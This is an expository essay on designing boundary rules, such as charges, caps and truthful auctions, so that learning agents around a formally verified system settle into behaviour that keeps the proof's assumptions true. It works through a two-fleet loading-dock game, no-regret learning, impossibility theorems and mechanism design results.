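# Designing the interactions at a verified system's boundary so that learning neighbours settle

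## Why a safety proof needs its neighbours to settle

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property, such as never exceeding a load limit, whereas testing only samples the system's behaviour. Every such proof covers a bounded system and assumes something about what lies outside it. A *verified domain* is a bounded system, such as a software library, an electricity substation or a loading dock, with a proof that it stays safe as long as the stated assumptions hold. Its *neighbours* are the outside parties that act at its boundary for their own ends, often through learning software. Its *operator* is whoever sets the rules at that boundary.

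Neighbours that learn keep adjusting to one another. Their behaviour may settle, or it may cycle or wander indefinitely, in which case a safety proof that assumes settled behaviour gives no protection. The operator can try to choose rules, charges and promises under which the neighbours provably settle. This draws on software verification, the theory of learning in games, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested people to a chosen result.

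### What a proof takes for granted

Engineers write the dependence down as an *assume-guarantee contract*. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theory. The assumption A describes what the surroundings must supply, and the guarantee G describes what the component does when A holds. For a loading dock, A might be that total traffic never exceeds 1.2, and G might be that no truck stands under a moving crane.

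*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a run of the system as satisfying the contract when "A implies G" is true of that run. An implication with a false premise is true, so if traffic reaches 1.3 and breaks A, the run satisfies the contract whatever happens under the crane. The proof is still correct, but it does not guarantee G for that run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies a matching condition to the outside world: an environment is valid only if all of its behaviours fall within A, so staying within A on average is not enough.

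*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a scheme in which a verifier shows that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. If those surroundings contain other learners, the world model has to cover how they learn.

A correct proof with too narrow an assumption can do harm, because people trust it. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, construct a small example from software, where AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs with little effort. A library lets client programs read a stream of data in pieces. The proof rules out crashes on every input up to 64 megabytes, but only for a client that opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A client that follows the rules but reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues propose proving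 safety for every legal sequence of calls instead, so that the result covers "every well-behaved client".

This remedy suits a library, whose documentation and code determine which calls are legal. At the dock it would mean proving safety for all the traffic that outside fleets are able to send, and the dock may not be safe with that much traffic. Another approach puts contracts on the neighbours as well. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each learning agent meets its own obligations and relies on the others to meet theirs, and local shields (software that restricts an agent's actions) enforce this. Whoever trains all the agents can install the shields, but an operator usually can't install them in someone else's fleet. The operator must instead work out what traffic the fleets will have an incentive to send, which makes the proof's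 assumption about traffic a claim about a game.

### The dock example

A game consists of some agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The *interface game* is the game the neighbours play at the domain's boundary: the permitted actions, the outcome each combination produces, and the charges or payments. Suppose two outside fleets use a verified dock. Fleet 1 sends traffic x1 and fleet 2 sends x2, each between 0 and 1, and fleet i earns

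x_i − ½x_i² − 2·x1·x2.

The first term can represent revenue, the second the rising cost of running more trucks, and the last the delay the fleets cause each other. The dock's proof assumes that x1 + x2 is at most 1.2.

A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. Fleet 1 gains by sending more as long as the slope of its payoff, 1 − x1 − 2·x2, is positive. Its best response is therefore 1 − 2·x2, or zero where that is negative. Likewise, fleet 2's best response is 1 − 2·x1, or zero where that is negative. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If both fleets send something in equilibrium, then x1 = 1 − 2·x2 and x2 = 1 − 2·x1, so each sends 1/3. If one fleet sends nothing, the other's best response is to send 1, and the best response to 1 is to send nothing. Either fleet can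 be the one that sends nothing, so the game has three equilibria.

| Traffic (x1, x2) | Total | Payoffs | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | ½ and 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 and ½ | yes |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 1/18 each | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 each | no |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −1½ each | no |

All three equilibria respect the limit of 1.2, which is enough for one established form of verification. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, describes the usual approach, which treats the environment as an opponent and requires the system to meet its specification against any strategy. *Rational verification* is a weaker requirement. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) defines it as requiring the property to hold only in runs where the agents in the environment act rationally for their own objectives, and a Nash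 equilibrium is one way to model such behaviour. The dock fails the adversarial test because the fleets can send 2 in total, but it passes the rational test when that test is applied to the equilibria of a single round.

Suppose the fleets learn in the simplest way, with each playing its best response to what the other did last round. They start at (0,0). Each sees an empty dock and sends 1, so total traffic is 2. Each then sees a full dock and sends 0. Play alternates between (0,0) and (1,1) forever, and the assumption fails every second round.

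The outcome depends on where the fleets start. If one begins above 1/3 and the other below, the same rule takes them to (1,0) or (0,1), where they stay. If both begin on the same side of 1/3, they end in the alternation, even if they start very close to the symmetric equilibrium. From (0.3, 0.3), for example, each fleet goes to 0.4, then 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 1, with its distance from 1/3 doubling at each step until it reaches a boundary. If starting points are spread evenly across the possible pairs, five in nine lead to the alternation. In those cases play never reaches an equilibrium, so a proof that the equilibria are safe does not help.

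### What a no-regret learner promises

Alternating fleets learn badly, and one might expect better software to solve the problem. Learners are usually judged by their *regret*, which is the payoff the best single fixed action would have earned minus the payoff the agent actually earned. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run. The alternating fleets fail this standard because each averages −¾ per round, while sending nothing throughout would have earned 0.

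If every agent has no regret, the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result of the field in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (2020). A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no agent could do better on average by always playing one fixed action. This condition is much weaker than Nash equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues point out that such a distribution can even put all its weight on strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do.

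The no-regret property is too weak to protect the dock. The fleets could repeat a seven-round schedule in which they play (1,0) three times, (0,1) three times and (1,1) once. Each fleet earns ½ in three rounds, nothing in three and −1½ in one, for a total of zero. The other fleet's traffic averages 4/7, and no fixed action earns more than zero against that, so neither fleet has any regret. Total traffic averages 8/7, about 1.14, so even a monitor that checked averages would detect no problem, yet traffic reaches 2 every seventh round on a dock built for 1.2. Particular no-regret algorithms may well avoid this schedule, but the no-regret property does not rule it out.

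*Follow the regularized leader* is the best-known family of these algorithms. An algorithm in this family adds up the payoff each action would have earned so far, then picks the mixture of actions that maximises total payoff minus a penalty for extreme mixtures. Multiplicative weights and online gradient descent, two standard algorithms, are special cases. Flokas and colleagues study the family in continuous time, in games with finitely many actions. They show that only *strict* equilibria, in which every agent has a unique best response, can be asymptotically stable, meaning that play starting nearby stays nearby and converges to the equilibrium. This rules out any equilibrium in which an agent randomises.

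In any game, a set of slightly different starting scores keeps the same volume as the scores change over time. Play therefore cannot converge on a fully mixed equilibrium, because that would shrink the set towards a point.

This can help or hurt an operator. If each fleet can send only 0 or 1, the dock game gains a mixed equilibrium in which each fleet sends 1 with probability ¼. Both then send 1 in one round out of sixteen, which breaks the proof's assumption, so it helps the operator that these learners will not stably settle there. The strict equilibria (1,0) and (0,1) remain. But some games have only a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, follow-the-regularized-leader has no stable equilibrium to settle at. For two-player zero-sum games like this one, Flokas and colleagues cite earlier work in which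 continuous-time learners circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance and learners that move in discrete steps drift away from it.

### The search for a rule that always settles

For more than seventy years, game theorists have been looking for a learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. If they found one, the operator could perhaps require neighbours to run it instead.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, attribute much of the failure to a limit on information. They call a rule *uncoupled* if an agent's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoff function. Most software that a fleet could realistically run is uncoupled, because a fleet can observe a rival's trucks but not the rival's accounts. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no rule in a broad class of smooth,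 deterministic uncoupled rules guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium. This holds even when every game has exactly one equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among several.

One of their two proofs uses three players in a ring, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, everyone plays each action with probability one half. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium to a point where player 1 plays its first action with probability, say, 0.51 and the others stay at one half. A convergent rule must hold player 1 still at that point. But player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also hold player 1 still there in the original game, where player 1's equilibrium probability is one half. The same argument applies to each player, so near the original equilibrium no player's rule corrects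 that player's own errors. The growth rates of small disturbances therefore sum to zero, so they cannot all be negative, as stability would require.

Hart and Mas-Colell also list exceptions to their theorem. Uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in some special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and dominance-solvable games. Their explanation is that knowing a game belongs to such a family tells an agent something about the other agents' payoffs. These exceptions matter more to an operator than the theorem does, because an operator who designs the interface game can choose its family.

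Randomness is another way around the theorem. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, whenever one exists. This helps a safety proof little, because agents experimenting at random may try (1,1) before they reach the equilibrium.

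*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on information. It presents a two-player game with three actions each in which no deterministic rule converges to the Nash equilibria, even if every agent knows everything. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. If all play converged to the loop, a thin band around it would have the same topological shape as the space of all strategies, which is impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not.

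Two features of the theorem limit its reach. The game is *degenerate*, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost all games lack. The definition of convergence is also demanding, because it requires a single measure of progress that falls along every path of play outside equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria, where it covers a set of games of positive measure and so no longer depends on coincidence, but they must assume that agents do not change their strategies at any approximate equilibrium. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), reports numerical evidence that the failure persists for approximation errors up to 0.09.

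Convergent rules exist for nondegenerate games. One simple rule is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but somebody has to find the equilibrium first. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes this objection precise. If agents could efficiently compute each step of the straight-line rule in every game, one could take a single step, search along the line it points to using a fast method from the paper, and find an equilibrium. But finding a Nash equilibrium is the standard hard problem in a complexity class called PPAD, and few researchers expect it to have a fast algorithm. Biggar and colleagues also construct a subtler rule, which divides the strategy space into regions that flow to different equilibria. Computing its steps efficiently would reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium, a problem also believed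 to be intractable.

They conjecture that this holds generally, meaning that if any rule with efficiently computable steps converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, then all of PPAD is easy. They do not prove the conjecture, and they give a formal reason to think that the usual style of argument cannot prove it. They do prove that such a rule cannot have an efficiently computable measure of progress unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. This partial result matters for verification because a measure of progress is the natural way to certify that play settles.

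These theorems give an operator good reason to stop looking for a learner that works in every game. In some games no deterministic rule converges, at least under the demanding definition of convergence that Milionis and colleagues use, but in others one can, as the exceptions listed by Hart and Mas-Colell show. An operator needs learning to succeed in only one game, and has some influence over which game that is.

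### When agents move at different times

Even in a fixed game, the order of moves can decide whether play settles. With the same payoffs and learning rule as before, play at the dock stops alternating if the fleets move one at a time instead of together. From (0,0), fleet 1 moves first and sends 1, fleet 2 responds with 0, and neither then has a reason to change.

However, neighbours on a network rarely share a clock. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2009) studies agents that may act at any time and whose rules depend only on a bounded history of recent play. The simplest example is repeated best response. When such agents respond to each other's moves and the system has two or more stable outcomes, some order of moves keeps it from ever settling, even though every agent keeps getting turns. For the dock, simultaneous moves are one such order.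 A later version, *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015), applies the result to Internet routing, circuit design, congestion control and other settings.

The theorem shows that a bad order of moves exists, but not that it is likely, and it doesn't cover no-regret learners that weigh their whole history. But a safety proof that allows any order of moves has to allow the bad one. This makes an interface game with a single stable outcome appealing, although the ring of three players shows that a single equilibrium is not enough to make learners settle.

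### What the operator can change

The operator seldom chooses the neighbours' software, but it controls much of the game they play and can restrict which actions are permitted. If it caps each fleet at 0.6, the total can never exceed 1.2, whatever the fleets learn. Best-responding fleets will still alternate, between (0,0) and (0.6, 0.6), but the assumption will hold. The cap does reduce the earnings of a fleet that has the dock to itself, which would have sent 1 and earned 0.5 but now sends 0.6 and earns 0.42. If the operator can enforce the cap and accept this loss, the fleets don't need to settle.

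The operator also has less blunt options. It can change the outcome rule, for instance by taking requests from the fleets and allocating slots itself. It can levy charges, which alter the payoff formula directly, or promise payments that depend on what both fleets do. It can also decide what each fleet sees of the other's bookings and fix the timing, as with the fleets that took turns.

We need to judge any design built from these levers by which learners it settles and how much it restricts. It might settle only fleets that best-respond in strict rotation, or every no-regret learner on any schedule. The restrictions include both the actions the neighbours may no longer take and the lost traffic that the dock could safely have handled.

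## Dominant strategies and truthful mechanisms

The fleets at the dock keep adjusting to one another because each fleet's best traffic level depends on the other's. An operator can remove that dependence by choosing rules under which one action is best for a fleet whatever its rival does. A strategy is *strictly dominant* if it yields a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the others do. It is *weakly dominant* if it never yields a lower payoff than any alternative but may tie with one. These ties determine whether learning software finds the strategy at all.

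Many mechanisms ask each agent to report its preferences, then compute an outcome and payments from the reports. Such a mechanism is *strategy-proof*, or truthful, if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the condition as

u_i(F(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(F(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ_i).

Here θ_i is agent i's true private information, θ_i′ is any false report, θ_−i is the other agents' reports, and F gives the outcome for each set of reports. The inequality must hold for every agent and every combination of reports. Because it uses "≥", truthful reporting need only be weakly dominant.

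### The second-price auction and the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The standard example is the *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest bid among its rivals is m. The bidder can make a mistake by bidding some b above v or some b below v.

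| False bid | Rival's bid m | Bidding v earns | Bidding b earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| b above v | below v | v − m | v − m |
| b above v | between v and b | 0 | v − m, a loss |
| b above v | above b | 0 | 0 |
| b below v | below b | v − m | v − m |
| b below v | between b and v | v − m, a gain | 0 |
| b below v | above v | 0 | 0 |

Bidding v is never worse, and it is strictly better when m falls between the two bids. Ties between bids don't change this. The proof works because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

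Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to choices among any set of outcomes, and by 1973 economists had what they now call the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule. Each agent i reports a value v_i(y) for every possible outcome y. The operator picks the outcome y* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

p_i = max_y Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y*).

The first term is the most that the other agents could get without agent i, and the second is what they get when it is present. Each agent therefore pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Its net payoff is its own true value at y*, plus the others' reported value at y*, minus a term it cannot influence. If it reports truthfully, the operator maximises the sum of those two values, so no false report does better. *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) gives a more general formula, in which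 the term agent i cannot influence may be any function of the others' reports. It cites an older result that, in many settings, every truthful mechanism that maximises total value has this form. For many other aims, impossibility theorems rule out a satisfactory truthful mechanism.

The operator could auction exclusive use of the dock for one round. A fleet with the dock to itself earns 0.5, so both fleets bid 0.5. The operator breaks the tie at random, and the winner pays 0.5 and keeps nothing. VCG over all pairs of traffic levels would give the same result, because 0.5 is the most the two fleets can earn between them.

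Total traffic in this auction never exceeds 1, so it stays below the dock's limit of 1.2 whatever the fleets bid. Truthful bidding affects only who gets the dock and at what price. A safety proof would need truthful reports if the operator used them to set a safety-critical value, such as a crane's speed. The drawback of keeping safety independent of the bids is that the fleets can no longer share the dock within a round, even at traffic levels that would be safe.

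### The case for predictable neighbours

Dominant-strategy mechanisms appeal to a seller because the seller can predict bids without assuming anything about what bidders believe, as *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) explains. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, notes that spying on rivals brings no strategic advantage. An operator would benefit greatly from being able to predict a fleet's behaviour from its preferences alone, but this prediction depends on four premises about the fleet.

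Truthful bidding is dominant only if the fleet cares about nothing but its own outcome and payment. A losing fleet that also wants its rival to pay more can do better by bidding above its own value, at no cost to itself as long as it still loses.

A fleet must also know its own value for the dock. If it judges that value partly from how eagerly its rival bids, it has no fixed number to report, and the table above does not apply.

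The fleet must then play each round only for that round's payoff. Li makes this assumption explicit in a footnote, writing that after the mechanism ends, one agent cannot send money to another or throw a brick through its window. Even within a single auction, truthful bidding can stop being dominant if bidders move in turn. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) considers a second-price auction in which each bidder sees the earlier bids. Suppose fleet 1 bids first, and fleet 2 plans to bid 0 if it sees a bid of 1 and 0.4 otherwise. With a value of 0.5, fleet 1 earns 0.1 by bidding truthfully and 0.5 by bidding 1. Repeated auctions with visible bids raise the same problem, because a bid can change a rival's later bids.

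Finally, the fleet must learn to stop using inferior actions. This condition fails even in the simplest auction, though it seems the safest of the four, at least for no-regret software.

### Learning bidders in a second-price auction

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two software agents that bid for their owners in a repeated second-price auction. The owners' values for the item are fixed at 1 and 0.5. Both agents use multiplicative weights. Each agent keeps a weight on every permitted bid, raises the weights of bids that would have earned more in the last round, and picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight. Neither may bid above its owner's value.

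If both bid truthfully, the owner with value 1 wins every time and pays 0.5. In a simulation of five million auctions, that owner won almost every time but paid only about 0.27 on average. Its agent's bids became uniform between 0.5 and 1, while the other owner's agent kept bidding over the whole range from 0 to 0.5, choosing higher bids only slightly more often. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the same pattern holds for any two unequal values.

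The proof tracks what each agent can learn from a round. The low bidder bids its full value of 0.5 at least as often as any other amount, because no other bid ever does better. Whenever it bids 0.5, the high bidder's agent sees that bids above 0.5 would have won at a profit and that lower bids would have lost. The high bidder's chance of bidding 0.5 or less therefore shrinks geometrically, so the expected number of rounds in which it does so is limited. The low bidder can learn only from those rounds, because when its rival bids above 0.5, bids of 0.1 and 0.5 both lose and earn zero, which leaves its weights unchanged. It therefore runs out of evidence for truthful bidding while it is still making some low bids.

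The learning succeeds by the usual standard, since neither agent has any regret and each pair of bids they settle into is a Nash equilibrium. The high bid can be anywhere above 0.5 and the low bid anywhere below. Truthful bidding is one of these many equilibria, but it isn't strict, because both bidders have other bids that give them the same payoff. This fits Flokas and colleagues' theorem that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms.

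Kolumbus and Nisan also cover *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose past total payoff trails another's by a wide margin. Despite the failure above, if two mean-based no-regret agents settle into a stable pattern in this auction, the bidder with the higher value always wins. The right fleet therefore gets the dock, which may satisfy an operator who cares only about allocation. But the low price is a problem for an operator who relies on it, and it also gives some owners a reason to enter false values into their own software.

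### Exploration

Losing bidders would learn more if their rivals' bids varied more. Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* that mean-based learners reach truthful bidding in second-price auctions, and in VCG auctions for several advertising slots, under two main conditions. All bidders must begin with a long phase of uniformly random bids. Their values must also be redrawn every round, and each possible value must have some minimum chance of being the highest among a bidder's rivals.

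During the random phase, a rival's bid sometimes equals the false bid that an agent is comparing with its true value. When it does, bidding truthfully has a real chance of earning more than the false bid. The truthful bid builds up a lead, which a mean-based algorithm eventually acts on. The lead keeps growing after the random phase ends because values are redrawn, so an agent that loses one round may win a later one.

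The guarantee is expensive. With n bidders, H bid levels, a random phase of T₀ rounds and a minimum chance τ for each level, the bound on the probability of untruthful bidding includes the term

4·exp(−τ²T₀ / (32n²H²)).

For two bidders with ten equally likely values, T₀ must be about 7.7 million for this term to fall to 1%. Feng and colleagues report that their simulated bidders converged much faster than the theory predicts, so a much smaller T₀ may be enough.

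Researchers disagree about which condition produces convergence. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (2021) attributes it to the exploration phase, while *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the redrawn values. Both seem to matter. With fixed values, the loser's lead stops growing soon after exploration ends, so the exploration must be long relative to the learner's step size. Either way, an operator can't count on exploration, because bidding at random sometimes means winning at a loss, and a fleet has little reason to accept that for the sake of the operator's price.

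### Randomised truthful auctions

The operator can supply the variation itself by changing the auction. Aggarwal and colleagues keep Kolumbus and Nisan's setting, in which values are fixed, no agent bids above its value, and agents learn after each round what every bid would have earned. They first show that no other deterministic auction solves the problem in general. In any deterministic truthful auction for one item where the auctioneer never pays the bidders, a loser pays nothing and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Once the winner has learned to bid above that threshold, the runner-up again earns zero from every permitted bid.

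The exception depends on how fast each side learns. Multiplicative weights scales each bid's weight by exp(η × payoff), where η is the *learning rate*. The winner takes about 1/η_W rounds to learn to win every time. In that period the runner-up's truthful bid gains a lead over its lower bids that is also proportional to 1/η_W. A low bid therefore keeps a weight, relative to the truthful bid, of roughly

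exp(−c·η_R/η_W)

for some constant c. With equal rates this is a fixed positive number, however many rounds follow. If η_R/η_W grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, the weight vanishes, and in second-price auctions and many other deterministic ones the runner-up learns to bid truthfully. But the owners choose these rates, usually without knowing who will be the runner-up. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that if the rates are fixed before both values are drawn from the same distribution, the runner-up fails to converge at least half the time.

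Their solution is an auction in which truthful bidding is strictly dominant. One such design, the *staircase auction*, picks one of the two bidders by a coin toss and gives it the item with probability equal to its bid. The operator can arrange the payments by drawing a price at random between 0 and 1 and selling to the chosen bidder if its bid is at least that high. A bidder with value v who bids b then earns on average

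½(vb − ½b²),

which is (v − b)²/4 less than it would earn by bidding v. This shortfall doesn't depend on the rival at all, so a bidder who would lose every second-price auction still has something to learn from.

Used alone, the staircase auction wastes much of the item's value. With values of 1 and 0.5, it gives the item to the high bidder half the time, to the low bidder a quarter of the time, and to nobody the remaining quarter. But the operator can run it in a randomly chosen 1% of rounds and hold second-price auctions in the rest. The low bidder then loses only 0.000625 per round by bidding 0 instead of 0.5, but these losses add up without limit. Once both agents bid truthfully, average revenue is about 0.498, compared with 0.27 in the pure second-price auction.

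Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, under this design, mean-based no-regret agents converge to truthful bidding whatever their learning rates, meaning the probability of a false bid goes to zero in later rounds. A weaker result holds for every no-regret learner: if each false bid lowers its payoff by at least γ on average, the share of rounds with false bids is at most its average regret divided by γ. In other games, coarse correlated equilibria can give positive probability to strictly dominated actions, but only where no single action is best in every round.

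Escudé and Sinander (2018), in *Strict strategy-proofness*, had already shown that any truthful mechanism can be made strictly truthful when each agent's private information is a single number. With a small probability δ, the operator allocates the item at random, with chances proportional to the reports, and adjusts the payments to match. Lowering δ brings the outcome arbitrarily close to the original.

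For learners, however, a smaller δ means a weaker signal and slower convergence. Aggarwal and colleagues measure the trade-off by comparing revenue over T rounds with what truthful bidders would pay in second-price auctions. If bidders learn by multiplicative weights at the usual learning rate, an operator who uses a single auction rule throughout must lose revenue of order T^(3/4). An operator who starts with a strictly truthful auction and later switches to second-price auctions can cut the loss to about √T, and no schedule does substantially better. The operator must fix the switching date in advance, because a date that depended on the bids would give bidders a reason to bid strategically.

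### Secure implementation

Another remedy keeps the ties but makes them harmless. Mechanism designers often settle for what Novikov calls partial implementation, in which at least one equilibrium gives the intended outcome. Saijo and colleagues define a much stricter standard, *secure implementation*, which requires that agents have dominant strategies leading to the intended outcome and that every Nash equilibrium lead there too.

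They prove that this is possible exactly when the goal is strategy-proof and has the *rectangular property*. The property requires that whenever no agent would earn more by switching to a truthful report while the others' reports stay the same, the outcome is already the one that would result if everyone reported truthfully. The second-price auction lacks this property because a losing bidder can lower its bid without affecting its own payoff and still change the price the winner pays.

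The argument of Saijo and colleagues extends to no-regret learners when values are fixed and the set of possible reports is finite. Truthful reporting is one fixed action, so in the long run a no-regret agent earns at least as much on average as it would have earned by always telling the truth. Because truth is dominant, the agent can't earn more than that in any round. False reports that earn less than the truth must therefore become vanishingly rare, and the rectangular property ensures that false reports that earn the same don't affect the outcome. This guarantee only limits how often bad rounds occur, so a safety proof would still have to tolerate occasional ones.

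Whether an operator can use secure implementation depends on what it is allocating. When the choice is among separate options, such as which fleet gets the whole dock, Saijo and colleagues find that no securely implementable rule maximises total value. Secure implementation is easier when the choice is continuous. Suppose two fleets must agree on an opening hour for the dock, and each loses the square of the distance between that hour and its preferred one. VCG sets the opening at the average of the two reported hours and charges each fleet the squared distance between the opening and the other's reported hour. A fleet that misstates its preference by two hours shifts the opening by one hour and ends up 2 units worse off, whatever the other reports.

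In that example truthful reporting is strictly dominant, but secure implementation doesn't require this. Saijo and colleagues also consider dividing a fixed quantity of a good among agents whose valuations are similar enough that nobody should receive all of it. An agent who receives none may be able to change its report slightly without affecting itself. With the right version of the payment formula, the change doesn't affect anyone else either.

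### Obvious strategy-proofness

Human bidders face a different difficulty, which is recognising that a strategy is dominant. Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where an agent could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent has such a strategy.

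A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values an item at $10 might bid $11 and win at $2, or bid $10 and lose, so the best result of the false bid beats the worst result of the true one. To see that $10 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, as in the table above.

In an *ascending clock auction*, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10. While the price is below $10, quitting earns nothing, and staying with a plan to quit at $10 can't lose money. Above $10, staying can't earn more than quitting, so the bidder never needs to think about its rivals. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent can recognise it as dominant by knowing the possible results of each plan, without being able to compare them case by case.

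The clock auction also requires less trust in the operator than sealed bids, where the winning fleet has to believe that the second-highest bid was real. Li shows that a rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism exactly when the operator can support it with promises to individual agents, where each agent could detect a breach of the promise made to it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) adds that in any obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group of agents can all strictly gain by deviating together. A fleet that quits early to help its rival gains nothing unless the rival pays it afterwards.

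People in laboratories bid truthfully more often with a clock than with sealed bids, although *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) finds that obvious strategy-proofness does not explain the whole difference. Clock auctions offer less benefit to software that learns only from payoffs. Li notes that choosing when to quit a clock auction is strategically the same as choosing a sealed bid. Against a rival that always stays past 0.5, an agent earns zero whether it quits at 0.1 or 0.5. Multiplicative weights applied to quitting prices would therefore stall as it does with sealed bids, and the operator would still need to randomise.

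## Repeated elimination of dominated actions, and which learners carry it out

An operator can manage without a dominant strategy if the fleets have some dominated actions, meaning actions that are strictly worse than an alternative whatever the rival does. Once both fleets stop using these, other actions may become dominated given what the rival still does, and the fleets can drop those too. *Iterated elimination* repeats the removal until no dominated action remains. The remaining actions form the *serially undominated set*, and a game is *dominance-solvable* if only one combination of actions remains. In a finite game, that combination is the only Nash equilibrium, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) note in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*.

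If every agent in a game has a strictly dominant strategy, one round of elimination solves the game. Dominance-solvable games are a wider class, because an agent's best action in them may depend on what the others do.

### The dock with a quadratic charge

In the original dock game elimination cannot start, because every traffic level from 0 to 1 is a best response to something the rival might send. Suppose the operator now charges each fleet x_i². Fleet i earns

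x_i − (3/2)x_i² − 2·x1·x2,

and its best response becomes (1 − 2x_j)/3, or zero where that is negative. It still has no dominant strategy, since it does best to send 1/3 to an empty dock and 1/9 when its rival sends 1/3. But its payoff falls steadily once its traffic passes the best response. Sending 1/3 is therefore strictly better than sending anything more, whatever the rival does. The same reasoning removes traffic that is too low, once the rival's highest levels have gone.

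| Round | Rival may send | Traffic that survives | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/9 to 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/9 to 1/3 | 1/9 to 7/27 | 14/27 |
| 4 | 1/9 to 7/27 | 13/81 to 7/27 | 14/27 |

The interval shrinks toward 0.2, the only level that is a best response to itself. The first round alone is enough for safety, because if neither fleet sends more than 1/3, the total stays far below 1.2.

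At (0.2, 0.2) each fleet earns 0.06 after paying a charge of 0.04, slightly more than the 1/18 it would earn in the symmetric equilibrium without the charge. But the fleets and the operator together gain only 0.2, whereas one fleet alone at an uncharged dock earns 0.5. A smaller charge would restrict traffic less, but with a charge of c·x_i², the interval shrinks to a point only if c is above ½. This is because a change in the rival's traffic moves the best response by up to 2/(1 + 2c) times as much.

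In games with *strategic complementarities*, an increase in one agent's action makes it more worthwhile for the others to increase theirs. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that the highest and lowest pure Nash equilibria of such a game bound the actions that survive elimination. An operator can therefore prove the game dominance-solvable just by proving that it has only one pure Nash equilibrium. The two-fleet dock belongs to this class if fleet 2's action is taken to be the traffic it holds back, 1 − x2. Healy and Mathevet, in *Designing Stable Mechanisms for Economic Environments*, warn that the bounds exclude nothing when equilibria lie at the corners of the action space, as they do in the uncharged dock, at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

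### Adaptive learners

Learners can reach the result of repeated elimination from experience, without each fleet having to work out what its rival would never do. Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, call learning *adaptive* if, for any given date, each agent eventually plays only actions that are undominated against what its rivals have done since then. An agent may weigh recent history as it likes, provided it eventually stops reacting to moves that its rivals have long abandoned. Such agents end up playing only actions in the serially undominated set, so in a dominance-solvable game their play converges to the equilibrium.

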